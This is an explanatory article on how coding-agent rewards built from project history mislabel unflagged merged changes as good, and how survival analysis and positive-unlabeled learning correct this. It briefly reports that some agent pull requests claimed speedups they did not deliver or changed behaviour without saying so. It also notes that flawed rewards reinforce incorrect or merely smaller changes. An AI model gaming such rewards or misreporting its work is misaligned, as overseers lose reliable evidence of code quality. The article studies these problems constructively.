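# Treating the absence of reverts as censored or positive-unlabeled data in reward learning

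## Why a change that has not been reverted is not yet known to be good

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, developers fit a numerical score, the reward, to evidence about which outputs were good, and then train a model to produce outputs that score highly. For coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision, one easily obtained source of evidence is a software project's history, which shows which of an agent's changes the project accepted and which of those the developers later had to undo or repair. Most accepted changes have no record of being undone or repaired, but that does not establish that all of them were good.

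A change that has not been reverted may be sound, or it may contain a defect that nobody has found yet, and a few days of history are not enough to tell which. Survival analysis treats such a change as censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was clear, while positive-unlabeled learning treats it as an example without a label. Both methods have been used in other fields, including online advertising. No published training run appears to have applied them to a coding agent, so the case for doing so rests largely on evidence from those other fields.

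### Merging, reverting and tracing

Most projects keep their code in Git, which stores the code's history as a series of commits, each a recorded set of edits. A contributor, human or agent, usually proposes commits in a pull request. The project's maintainers may comment on it, ask for revisions and run tests before they either close it or merge it into the main branch, the shared copy of the code. A *merged change* is a commit or pull request that maintainers have accepted into the main branch, and it is the natural unit to reward.

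A revert is a new commit that undoes an earlier one. It is the clearest sign of trouble, but it can also come from redesign or routine maintenance, which is why Nachuma and Zibran (2026) declined to use reverts as a main outcome in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*. Developers can also leave a faulty change in place and fix it later. The fix then has to be linked to the change that caused the problem, usually with the SZZ algorithm. SZZ takes the lines that the fix altered and uses Git's "blame" command to find the earlier commit that last changed them. If a fix in June rewrites a line that last changed in March, SZZ attributes the bug to the March commit.

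This tracing is error-prone. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites evidence that changing only the algorithm for comparing file versions alters SZZ's output for 6% to 13% of bug-fix commits. Still, tracing divides merged changes into two usable groups. A merged change is a *flagged change* if someone has traced a revert or a defect fix to it, and an *unflagged change* if no one has done so yet.

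### How outcomes become rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely. When the true outcome arrives late or is hard to obtain, developers can train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the reward from the attempt itself.

For code, the reward usually comes from running the program. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends execution wherever a compiler or test suite is available. Merged changes often supply the tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) splits a merged pull request into the fix and its tests, restores the project to its state before the fix, and rewards an agent if its own attempt passes those tests. Other methods use the accepted code directly. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes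 SWE-RL, which rewards similarity to the historical patch. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from 16.4 million pull requests, discarded the unmerged ones along with other noise, and trained a model to reproduce about two million of the rest.

Rewards can also come from real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can ship a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the share of the agent's edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%. Users' feedback typically arrives within an hour of a suggested edit, which is soon enough to catch an edit that the user dislikes on sight but too soon to catch a fault that shows up only on an unusual input a month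 later.

Counting a hidden defect as a success does more damage than adding noise. The Qwen Team point out that when an incorrect solution passes the tests, the reward is too high and training reinforces the incorrect behavior. The same happens when a defective change earns full reward because no one has flagged it.

### What a merge is worth

This would matter little if maintainers caught nearly all defects before merging. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested part of that assumption in *Merged, Not Measured*. They collected 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or leaner, then re-executed 30 of the merged ones, measuring the code before and after the change at three workload sizes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made things worse.

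They also generated new tests for the altered lines. Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the program's behavior in ways that the pull request did not mention, on inputs its own tests never reached. One fix had introduced a binary search that missed a key if the user inserted keys in descending order. The project later repaired this bug, but until then the fix's history looked exactly like that of a sound change.

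The thirty fixes are a small sample, and Qi and colleagues chose them because they had a test change and were feasible to run, so the proportions do not generalize to all merged changes. In their larger sample, projects that had previously merged at most 40% of their agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The kind of inefficiency and the kind of remedy made little difference, so a merge is better evidence about the project than about the code.

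In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran SonarQube, a program that inspects code without executing it, on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. They found that 190 of the fixes had introduced at least one new warning. Most of the warnings concerned maintainability, and none is a confirmed defect.

Rejection is also a noisy label. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that only 35.7% were clear failures by the agent. The others were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, or for no visible reason. Outcomes after the merge are therefore useful evidence, provided that the trainer interprets them correctly.

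### Four steps behind every record

A merged change acquires its record in four steps:

1. The change contains a defect or it does not. Write y = 1 for a defective change and y = 0 for a sound one. Nobody observes y directly.
2. If there is a defect, someone finds it after a delay, perhaps because a user hits the failing input.
3. Someone, or some program, traces the defect to the change. Until then the change's own record stays clean, even if the whole team knows about the bug.
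4. Observation stops on some date, typically the day on which a researcher downloads the history to build a training set.

Let z = 1 for a flagged change and z = 0 for an unflagged one. With perfect tracing, z = 1 only if the change is defective (y = 1) and the defect is found and traced to it before observation stops. The *discovery delay* is the time from merge until the defect has been both found and traced. An unflagged change may therefore be sound, have a defect that has not yet been found, or have a defect that was found but never linked to it.

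Researchers who predict defects in human-written code met this problem before coding agents arrived. In *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta (2021) studied 19 Apache Software Foundation projects, labeling each class (a self-contained block of Java code) as defective or clean. In the BookKeeper project, anyone who labeled the class BookieProtocol at release 8 would have marked it clean. After release 11, the release 8 version counted as defective because a bug that had been there all along had been discovered. Falessi and colleagues call classes that are wrongly labeled clean for this reason "snoring".

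Time can change a label from clean to defective but not the reverse, because a defect that someone has found and fixed stays on the record. All 15 classifiers that Falessi and colleagues tested found a smaller share of the truly defective classes after training on labels with snoring, but their precision (the share of their alarms that were right) did not change significantly. A reward model trained on such labels would probably err in the same way, more by missing bad changes than by rejecting good ones, though nobody seems to have measured this for agents.

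### Censoring, survival and hazard

Survival analysis starts with each change's *time at risk*, the time during which it was under observation and could still have been flagged. Let T be the number of days from a change's merge to its flag, with T infinite if it would never be flagged. Let C be the number of days from the merge to the end of observation. The time at risk is the smaller of T and C. The data contain this number and z, which indicates whether the change was flagged by the end of observation.

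An unflagged change is *right-censored*, which means we know only that T is greater than C. On a timeline, the unknown part lies to the right. An unflagged change that is 30 days old contributes 30 days without a flag to the analysis, but it does not count as a success.

The *survival function* is the probability that a change is still unflagged at age t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The *hazard* is the rate at which flags arrive at age t among the changes that have not yet had one:

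h(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + Δ | T ≥ t) / Δ, for a very short interval Δ

A hazard of 0.002 per day means that, of 1,000 changes still unflagged, about two will be flagged in the next day. The hazard function h(t) and the survival function S(t) determine each other, since S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du). Analysts often compare two groups using a *hazard ratio*, which is one group's hazard divided by the other's, with 1 meaning no difference. Rahman and colleagues use it to compare agents' code with human code, but they time any modification of a line, whether or not the line was faulty.

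### A worked example

Suppose an agent has 1,000 changes merged on the same day, and 20% of them are defective. Suppose also that every defect is eventually discovered and can be traced, and that the discovery delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of 90 days. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and real delays are messier.

The share of defects that someone has found and traced by age t days is 1 − exp(−t/90). At day 30 this is 28.3%, so about 57 of the 200 defective changes are flagged. The other 143 are among the 943 unflagged changes and make up about 15% of them. A trainer who labels every unflagged change "good" at this point rewards about 143 defective changes and penalizes 57, so about 2.5 defective changes get the wrong label for every one that gets the right label.

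The survival function here is S(t) = 0.8 + 0.2 exp(−t/90). It is 0.943 on day 30 and levels off at 0.8, the share of sound changes. The hazard falls from about 2.2 flags per day per 1,000 unflagged changes at the start to 1.7 on day 30 and 0.4 on day 180. The daily chance of finding any given undiscovered defect stays constant. The hazard falls only because defective changes leave the unflagged pool as people find them, while sound ones stay.

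### Why the newest agent looks best

Suppose two equally good versions of the agent have 1,000 merged changes each. Version A's changes are 180 days old and version B's are 30 days old.

| | Version A (180 days) | Version B (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Truly defective | 20% | 20% |
| Share of defects flagged so far | 86% | 28% |
| Flagged changes | 17.3% | 5.7% |
| Defective but unflagged, per 1,000 | 27 | 143 |

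Version B appears three times as safe as version A when judged by flags alone. If an unflagged change earns a reward of 1 and a flagged one earns 0, B averages 0.943 and A averages 0.827, but the whole difference is due to the age of the changes. A reward model fitted to the pooled records would learn to favor whatever distinguishes B's code from A's, including naming and commenting style.

The bias is large enough to hide a real decline. As many as 61% of Version B's changes could be defective before its flagged share at day 30 reached A's 17.3%. Because the latest version of an agent always has the newest changes, a team that tracks raw revert rates can see steady progress across releases when there is none.

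### The same records as positive-unlabeled data

*Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning* means training a classifier from labeled examples of one class, called positive, and an unlabeled mixture of both classes. Here, flagged changes are the positive examples and unflagged changes are the mixture. "Positive" therefore means *defective* in this setting, so a positive example receives negative reward.

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this problem for advertising at Twitter, where a "positive" is a user who clicks on an ad. Each example has features x, a true label and an observed label, but the learner doesn't see the true label. A learner that treats every ad not yet clicked as a negative tends to underestimate the click rate, just as a naive count underestimates version B's defects.

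The central quantity in PU learning is the *label frequency*, the share of defective changes that have been flagged so far, or P(z = 1 | y = 1). The basic form of the method assumes that every defective change is equally likely to have been flagged, whatever its features. Dividing the flagged share of changes by the label frequency then gives the true defect rate.

The two views differ on that assumption. Survival analysis uses the age of each record, which basic PU learning discards. When the changes from versions A and B are pooled, the label frequency is 57%, and dividing the 11.5% of changes that were flagged by 0.57 gives the true defect rate of 20%. But applying the same divisor to each version separately gives defect rates of 30% for A and 10% for B. These estimates are correct on average but wrong for each version, and B's defect rate still appears to be a third of A's.

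Ktena and colleagues note the same weakness in advertising, where a recent click on an ad has had less time to lead to a purchase than an old one. As a remedy, they describe a *delayed-feedback model*, which jointly estimates whether an event will ever happen and how long it takes to appear. Like PU learning, this model allows an unlabeled example to belong to either class, but it also accounts for how much time has passed.

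## Building the records: which event, which clock, which unit

In the comparison of versions A and B, the age and flag of every change were given. A Git history contains neither in usable form, so before fitting a model, a trainer has to turn the commits into a table with one row per change. Each row needs a start time, an end time, the type of event that ended the record (or a note that nothing did) and features of the change as it stood at the merge.

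Each column involves a choice that can alter the result. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) examined ten such choices using 32.5 million line births (lines added to a project) in 120 TypeScript repositories. All ten changed a conclusion or would have, and six were his own earlier mistakes. Rahman and colleagues varied nine choices in analyzing code from coding agents, and could make the same agent's code appear to last longer or shorter than human code. Both studies timed changes to lines of code, whatever the reason, so their figures are not defect rates, but anyone building records for a reward faces the same choices.

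### Listing the merged changes

A company that trains its own agent can look up the agent's changes in its logs, but anyone working from public repositories has to infer authorship from traces such as bot accounts, branch names and co-author lines. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for these traces and compared the result with AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents. The pull requests missed 79% of the repositories where commits showed that Claude Code was used. Commits revealed almost none of the repositories that used Codex, because projects often squash a pull request into a single commit, which removes the agent's name.

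The mix of tasks also differs between the two channels. Bug fixes made up 27% of Devin's classified pull requests but 46% of its direct commits. Fitting a reward to pull requests alone would therefore train it on an unrepresentative mix.

The next step is to find the commit that brought each pull request into the main branch. Rahman and colleagues matched 2,488 of their 2,794 pull requests to a commit within 180 seconds of the recorded merge time. They matched most of the others using a commit message that named the pull request.

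### Reverts as the event

A revert is the easiest event to record. Git's standard revert message includes the identifier of the commit being undone, so a program can match the revert to that commit if the developer keeps the message. But published revert rates for agent code range from 0.17% to 14.5%, partly because researchers counted different things.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. It checked later commits to each pull request's most-changed file and flagged those with revert-like messages. The paper describes no step for matching a revert to the pull request, so a commit that undid someone else's work in the same file could count too. The method also misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without saying so.

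Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, report that 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests contain a reverting commit. This may not be a rate of reverts after merging, because an agent that undoes its own earlier step during review also creates a reverting commit. The denominator also includes pull requests that were never merged. It covers almost all of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's subset of popular projects, and Nachuma and Zibran found that maintainers had merged only 71.5% of those, and only 43.0% of Copilot's.

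Khosravani and Mockus counted commits instead of pull requests, and compared each agent with humans working in the same projects.

| Study | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Merged pull requests with a revert-style commit to their most-changed file within 90 days | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, humans 11.5%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% |
| Oukay and colleagues | Agent pull requests, merged or not, that contain a reverting commit | All agents 2.66%, from 0.7% (Codex) to 7.6% (Copilot) |
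| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits | Aider 0.17% (humans 0.90%), Claude Code 1.1% (humans 1.6%), OpenHands 1.38% (humans 1.03%) |

At a rate of 1.1%, 10,000 changes yield only 110 reverts to train on. Those reverts also have different causes. When Oukay and colleagues read 500 reverting commits, they attributed 22.13% to incorrect function and about as many to side effects and overengineering. Other common causes were poor code quality and trouble with dependencies. A revert is still useful because it shows that developers did not want the change, but it doesn't always indicate a defect.

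### Tracing a fix back to its cause

Traced bug fixes are closer than reverts to what the reward should measure, and they include faults that developers fixed without a revert. The trainer first has to select the commits that fix defects, using their messages or links to bug reports, so that SZZ can trace each fix back through the lines it changed. The blame command then has to run on the version just before the fix, because the fix replaced the faulty lines.

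Both the selection and the tracing can go wrong. Rahman and colleagues cite one study in which 33.8% of bug reports in five projects were misclassified, and another in which 36% of the commits identified as bug fixes by keyword were false positives. Up to 15% of fixes contain unrelated edits, and refactoring, which reorganizes code without changing what it does, accounts for 19.9% of the lines that fixes remove. SZZ can then label a sound change as the source of a bug because the fix removed one of its lines for an unrelated reason.

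Blame adds its own errors, because the last commit to touch a line may only have reformatted it. In the work that Rahman and colleagues cite, line-level blame identified the commit that introduced a piece of code in 75% to 91% of cases, compared with 94.5% to 99.2% for blame on tokens, the individual names and symbols in a line.

SZZ cannot trace some defects because their fixes don't delete or alter any existing line. For example, a developer might repair a crash just by adding a missing check. The change that caused the crash would then stay unflagged however long the trainer waits. The label frequency therefore levels off below 100%, and a survival model that treats the remaining unflagged changes as sound will overstate the number of sound changes.

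Instead of tracing individual lines, Khosravani and Mockus tried blaming whichever commit last touched the same file. On 357 pairs of fixes and files, this shortcut agreed with line-level SZZ 99% of the time on whether an AI or a human had made the earlier change. But line-level SZZ attributed only 1.1% of the pairs to an AI, so answering "human" every time would have agreed about as often. The comparison also did not test whether the shortcut finds the particular change at fault, which is needed to assign a reward.

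Another option is to look for later fixes directly and verify each one. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) does this for merged agent pull requests, using human checks and a language model whose judgments align with them. Verifying fixes takes more work than running SZZ, but it can catch a fix that only adds lines.

### Why "any modification" is too broad

The third candidate event is any later change to the code. Such changes are common, and recording them doesn't require judging why they were made. In Rahman and colleagues' data, developers or agents had modified between 20% and 25% of lines by the end of 2025, depending on who wrote the lines. But after correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that only about one in four of the modifying commits fixed a defect. A trainer who treated every modification as a flag would punish the agent mostly for code that someone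 later extended or tidied.

Separating fixes from other modifications requires an intent classifier, a program that assigns a purpose to each commit. Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules with three language models on 618 commits labeled by hand. They measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The keyword rules scored 0.38 and the models 0.69 to 0.71. Two human raters who labeled 100 of the same commits had a kappa of 0.68.

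One commit in the data is titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". It restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. The keyword rules labeled it a defect fix because of the word "fix", while two of the three models labeled it an improvement to existing code.

Such errors can reverse a finding. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agent code receives more corrective maintenance than human code, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data and got 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1, so we can't tell from their data whether agent or human code needs more fixes. Xia and Miller checked their rules against 100 commits and reached a kappa of 0.94, so their rules were probably better than the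 keywords Rahman and colleagues used.

Language models are cheap enough for this job, since classifying 5,303 commits with all three cost about $47. They did about as well from the commit message alone as with the code. Their label matched the human one 86% of the time when all three agreed, but the majority was right in only 54% of cases when they split two to one, so those are the commits to give to a person.

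It is safest to store reverts, traced fixes and other modifications as separate event types. The trainer can then count reverts and traced fixes as flags, and change the definition of a flag later without mining the history again.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Most studies of agent code after the merge start the clock at the merge, whose date is public and exact. But users may not run the code until the next release. In a project that releases every six weeks, a change merged just after one release waits almost six weeks for the next, and those weeks look like evidence of safety if the clock starts at the merge.

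Starting the clock at the release removes that delay for defects that only users can trigger. But developers and automated tests run the main branch before the release, and a fault they find then would have a negative age. Many projects also deploy every merge, which makes the merge and release dates nearly the same. Starting at first use would be more accurate still, if the trainer has logs of it.

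The clock can also count usage rather than days. Suppose a defect causes a failure once in every 1,000 runs. The first failure will probably come within a day or so in a function that runs 1,000 times a day, but will take almost three years on average in a job that runs once a day. Thirty days without a failure are therefore much stronger evidence that the function is sound than that the job is. This difference in usage is one reason detection is uneven across a codebase.

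Usage data are usually private, and there seems to be no published comparison of these clocks for agent code. A reasonable default is to start the clock at the merge and store the release date and any usage counts in separate columns, so that the trainer can recompute the time at risk.

The record ends at a flag, an event that makes a flag impossible, or the cut-off date of the data, whichever comes first. For a traced fix, the end time is the date of the fix, because SZZ cannot run until the fix exists. A bug report would date the discovery earlier and more accurately, but developers fix many bugs without filing one.

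### Deleted, moved and rewritten code

Code can disappear before anyone finds the defect in it. If a team deletes a module in April, nobody will trace a fix to it in May. Survival analysts call the deletion a *competing event*, an event after which the event of interest can no longer be seen.

Competing events are common. Gurov followed about two million lines in one of his samples and recorded the first thing that happened to each:

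| First event | Share of lines |
|---|---|
| Removed together with its file | 15.3% |
| Deleted in a bulk edit (more than 20 lines of the file) | 10.3% |
| Deleted in a local edit | 8.2% |
| Rewritten in a local edit | 12.3% |
| Rewritten in a bulk edit | 5.0% |
| Only reformatted | 2.6% |
| Nothing before observation ended | 46.3% |

Before recording a deletion, the trainer must check that the code is gone. Git's ordinary diff reports a line as one deletion and one addition if someone moves it or renames a variable in it. Gurov therefore matched each deleted line with similar added lines, first in the same file and then elsewhere. He found that 8.3 million of the deleted lines had survived, 1.8 million in another file and 6.5 million in rewritten form. The median lifetime of a line is 1.3 years if moves and rewrites count as deletions, but 3.0 years if lines are followed through their rewrites.

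By his own checks, this matching finds about three in four true deaths and almost never reports a false one. Rahman and colleagues found a similar problem in tools that track a line by its position in the file. Only 35.9% of the modifications that such a tool reported were real, compared with 98.7% when they tracked the line itself through moves and renames.

Different kinds of ending also need separate models. Gurov shows this with *concordance*, the share of pairs of code lines in which the event came sooner for the line with the higher predicted risk. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Within-project concordance compares only lines from the same project, so learning that one project deletes more code than another doesn't improve a model's score.

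Within-project concordance was about 0.56, barely better than guessing, when any change to a line counted as its end. It rose to 0.71 when only local revisions counted, meaning edits that touched at most 20 lines of the file. Removing a line in bulk or along with its file usually reflects a decision about a whole feature, and mixing such removals with local revisions hid a pattern that the model's inputs could predict.

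This does not show that defects are equally predictable. Gurov set aside obvious cases, such as leftover debugging output, and read 40 lines that his model had placed among the riskiest. Developers revised 22 of them within a year, but mostly in small follow-up changes, such as renaming a label together with its key.

#### When to stop counting

A competing event should end the time at risk. Gurov discovered that his own software had broken this rule by counting rewritten lines as still at risk of deletion, even though they no longer existed in their original form. The error affected 19.8% of the sample and added an average of 1,081 days at risk per affected line. Epidemiologists call such extra time *immortal time*, because the event cannot happen during it.

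The extra time inflated the totals and distorted the results. Longer lines' protection from removal appeared to grow with age, as the hazard ratio for line length (in tokens) fell from 0.755 in the first 90 days to 0.691 after a year. When he ended each record at the rewrite, the ratio instead rose from 0.789 to 0.896, so the protection weakened with age.

The Fine–Gray model, a legitimate analysis, deliberately keeps records at risk after their code disappears. It estimates what share of all changes will eventually be reverted, given that other events remove some of them first. That could help a team predict how many reverts to expect. But a reward should reflect whether the change was defective, so the clock should stop when the code disappears.

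Stopping the clock when a change is deleted assumes that the change had the same risk as similar changes that stayed. If a team deletes a module because it keeps failing, this assumption is wrong and the model will underestimate the defect rate. Reading a sample of the deletions would show how often this happens.

The record of a merged change need not end when its code is moved, rewritten or reformatted, because a defect can survive all three. The trainer should follow the code through these edits and end the record only when the code is gone. If the lines disappear gradually, one option is to store the share that remains and end the record when it falls below a threshold. In an earlier study, Rahman and Shihab counted a block or file as modified once a set share of its added lines had changed, and tried thresholds of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

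### Lines, hunks or pull requests

Each row could represent a single line, a *hunk* (a block of consecutive added lines) or a whole merged change. Lines show where a fault lies and provide many rows. But agents submit whole changes and maintainers accept them whole, which favors using one row per merged change. Hunks fall in between, although a fault can span several of them.

The choice of unit affects how much each piece of work counts. In Rahman and colleagues' data, one pull request to the pdfme project contained 36,537 lines, 41.7% of all the lines Devin added, and only 4.8% of those lines were later modified. The hazard ratio for modification of Devin's code relative to human code was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each hunk did. To give every pull request the same total weight in a table of lines, the trainer can weight each line by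 one divided by the number of lines in its pull request.

Requiring long follow-up can exclude large changes by accident. When Rahman and colleagues kept only the pull requests with at least eight months of history, the pdfme pull request dropped out and the line-level ratio rose from 0.90 to 1.70. Ending follow-up at five months for the same smaller set gave 1.72, so the ratio rose because pull requests were missing, not because follow-up was longer.

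The records should also exclude files that nobody edits by hand, such as copies of outside libraries and code generated by tools. Including these files raised the share of human lines that were modified from 25.0% to 46.5%, mostly because of one bundled file.

A drawback of using merged changes as rows is that larger changes have more places for a defect. In Kraishan's data, the median human pull request changed 52 lines and the median Claude Code pull request changed 495. If every line had an independent 0.1% chance of a defect (an invented figure), about 5% of the 52-line changes and 39% of the 495-line changes would be defective. A reward that ignores size would then teach the agent to submit smaller changes, whether or not that improved the code, so size should be included as a feature.

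### Many rows, few independent observations

A table with hundreds of thousands of rows can contain much less information than the same number of independent rows, because lines in the same repository often change in the same commit and projects differ greatly in how much code they remove. Gurov estimated that the underlying hazard of removal in a fast-changing project (the 90th percentile) was 12.5 times that in a slow one (the 10th).

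Statisticians allow for this by clustering the standard errors, which means treating repositories rather than rows as the independent observations when calculating uncertainty. For Devin's lines, clustering raised the standard error of the log hazard ratio from 0.008 to 0.38.

Rahman and colleagues tested the effect on a *specification curve*, a set of analyses covering every workable combination of choices. Their 88 specifications were split evenly between Devin and a group of agents that developers supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot. Of the 22 that compared Devin with human code across all repositories, 15 showed Devin's code being modified sooner when every row was treated as independent. Clustering by pull request left nine, and clustering by repository left three. Randomly shuffling the Devin and human labels on pull requests often produced at least as many.

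Within the same repositories, Devin's code and human code did not differ significantly in any of the 22 specifications. But only 31 repositories contained both, so the comparison could have detected only a difference that was roughly threefold or larger. The results for the supervised agents were more consistent. With clustering by repository, their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 specifications, 19 showed no difference, and one showed the opposite.

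Every row should therefore include its repository and pull request. When Gurov clustered by repository, nine of his fifteen apparently significant effects were no longer significant.

### Features and leakage

Features should contain only what was known at the merge. Useful ones include the size of the change, each file's age and number of recent commits, and whether the change created the file or edited tests. Even features that look harmless can include later information. For example, Gurov measured how rare a line's text was across all his repositories. That count included code written after the line, so he had to recompute it for his prediction models.

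A feature can also measure something other than its name suggests. In an early model, Gurov found that a line's entropy, a measure of how varied its characters are, was the strongest predictor that the line would not be deleted. But entropy mostly measured the line's length, and it had no effect once length was accounted for.

Information can also leak through the split between training and test data. Gurov trained a model to rank lines by their risk of removal. Concordance was 0.83 when he split the lines by file, but 0.72 when he trained on older lines and tested on newer ones. Within projects, the figures were 0.71 and 0.61. Lines from the same commit tend to survive or be removed together, and splitting by file had put parts of the same commit in both the training and test sets. Rows from one merged change should stay in the same set, and the test changes should be newer than the training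 changes.

### Five sample records

The records below are invented. They all come from a history downloaded on June 30, 2026. As before, z is 1 for a flagged change.

| Change | Repository | Lines added | Merged | Record ends | Days at risk | What ended the record | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 240 | March 1 | March 4 | 3 | Revert | 1 |
| B | P | 35 | March 10 | May 18 | 69 | Traced bug fix | 1 |
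| C | Q | 410 | March 15 | April 24 | 40 | Deletion of the module | 0 |
| D | Q | 60 | March 20 | June 30 | 102 | Cut-off date | 0 |
| E | R | 52 | June 20 | June 30 | 10 | Cut-off date | 0 |

Someone reformatted change D on April 2, but its code was still in use and a defect could still have been found, so its record continues to the cut-off. Change E has the same z as D but was at risk for only a tenth as long.

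Together the five changes were at risk for 224 days and had two flags, or 8.9 flags per 1,000 days. If the trainer had left C at risk until June 30, the total would have been 291 days and the rate 6.9. The extra 67 days, from a module that had been deleted, would have made the surviving code look safer without adding any evidence about it.

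## How long to wait before calling a change clean

Changes D and E in the sample records differ in age, and the simplest way to account for this is to set a *waiting period*, a fixed time after which an unflagged change counts as clean. If the waiting period is 90 days, D counts as clean because it is 102 days old, and E has no label yet because it is 10 days old. C never gets a label because the team deleted its module after 40 days.

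The idea comes from just-in-time defect prediction, where researchers train classifiers to predict at commit time whether a change will introduce a defect. A reward model for merged changes makes much the same prediction, and its labels arrive late for the same reason.

### The procedure

Cabral, Minku and colleagues (2019), in *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, describe the procedure for a classifier that keeps learning as a project grows. Applied to merged changes, with a waiting period of ω days, it has four steps:

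1. Store the features of each newly merged change without a label.
2. If someone flags the change before it is ω days old, label it defective and train on it at once.
3. If the change reaches ω days without a flag, label it clean and train on it.
4. If someone flags it after that, switch the label to defective and train on it again.

The procedure works with any classifier. Step 4 does not erase what the model learned from the wrong label. Some delayed-feedback models handle this problem by reweighting the duplicates.

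A change can be labeled defective as soon as it is flagged, but clean only after ω days, which can mislead a reward model. If ω is 90, the 57 flagged changes from version B in the earlier comparison enter the training data as defective, while its other 943 changes are left out because they are only 30 days old. The model would learn to treat features common in B's changes as signs of a defect. This penalizes new versions, which the naive count favored.

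One remedy is to also hold back flagged changes until they are ω days old. Cabral and colleagues tested this on ten projects with a classifier that used a fixed correction for the rarity of defects. Holding back flagged changes reduced the share of defective changes the classifier caught from 47% to 37%, but raised the share of clean changes it recognized from 70% to 85%. The average G-mean, the square root of the product of the two shares, hardly changed (45% and 46%). The delay therefore helps defect prediction little overall, but a trainer who compares agent versions needs it.

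Late corrections cause a milder form of the same problem. With ω at 90 days, 17.3% of version A's 180-day-old changes are labeled defective, compared with 12.6% for an equally good version whose changes are only 90 days old. To compare the two fairly, the trainer can count only the flags that arrived in each change's first 90 days, which gives 12.6% for both. That is well below the true rate of 20%, but the error is the same for both versions as long as people find their defects equally quickly.

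### How long defects take to surface

Cabral and colleagues used SZZ to measure discovery delays in ten GitHub projects with histories of six to fourteen years. The delays ranged from one day to 4,210 days, or about eleven and a half years.

| Project | Quarter of defects found by day | Half found by day | Three quarters found by day | Longest delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 2 | 15 | 139.5 | 2,078 |
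| Camel | 2 | 29 | 266 | 3,346 |
| Fabric8 | 5 | 40 | 153.5 | 1,110 |
| Broadleaf | 5 | 43 | 285.5 | 2,906 |
| Nova | 20 | 97 | 268 | 2,355 |
| Neutron | 30 | 103 | 272 | 2,079 |
| NPM | 22 | 113 | 363.5 | 2,379 |
| JGroups | 10 | 117 | 592 | 3,821 |
| Tomcat | 11 | 201 | 871 | 4,210 |
| Spring Integration | 75 | 416.5 | 1,030 | 3,542 |

Cabral and colleagues recommend waiting 90 days, partly because the median delay was below or close to 90 days in eight of the ten projects. But it was below 90 days in only four. In the other six, a 90-day wait would have initially mislabeled more than half of the defective changes as clean, and in every project it would have mislabeled more than a quarter.

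The delays are also more spread out than in the running example, where a quarter of defects surface by day 26, half by day 62 and three quarters by day 125. In Camel, developers found a quarter of the defects within two days, but another quarter took more than 266 days. These figures are probably too low, since they include only defects found before the histories ended, around the start of 2018.

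#### Newer measurements on agent code

All ten histories predate coding agents, and follow-up of agent code has been short. Some of the studies that *Will It Survive?* (2026) reviews stopped following the code after three weeks, 30 days or 90 days.

*Who Finishes the Job?* has the most useful data on timing. Among 4,505 merged agent pull requests with a full 30 days of follow-up, 203 (4.5%) had a verified fix, compared with 2.6% of human pull requests. In both groups, half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week.

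Camel's developers found about half of the first month's defects within two days, but many other defects took most of a year to surface, so the early finds don't show that most defects surface within a month. Yet even a short wait can remove much of the data on a new agent. Requiring a full 30 days excluded 67 of the 130 Claude Code pull requests because maintainers had merged them too recently.

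#### Security defects

Vulnerabilities take much longer to find. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines how to label the commits that introduce them. The researchers measured the time from introduction to fix for Linux kernel vulnerabilities whose fixes name the original commit. Developers fixed fewer than 3% within a month and another 29% within a year. The remaining 68% took more than a year, including 28% that took more than five. A 90-day wait would mislabel at least two thirds of these commits as clean. Tran and colleagues therefore restricted their Linux data to commits from 2020 and 2021, to allow about five years for discovery.

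Slow discovery may already affect comparisons between agent and human code. Xia and Miller ran the security scanner Semgrep on both and found 1.51 times as many high-severity warnings per line in agent code as in human code. The hazard ratio for later security fixes was only 1.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.75. Developers may not have found the vulnerabilities in agent code yet, although false alarms from the scanner could also explain the gap.

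### What a longer wait costs

In the running example, where 200 of 1,000 changes are defective, a longer wait steadily improves the labels:

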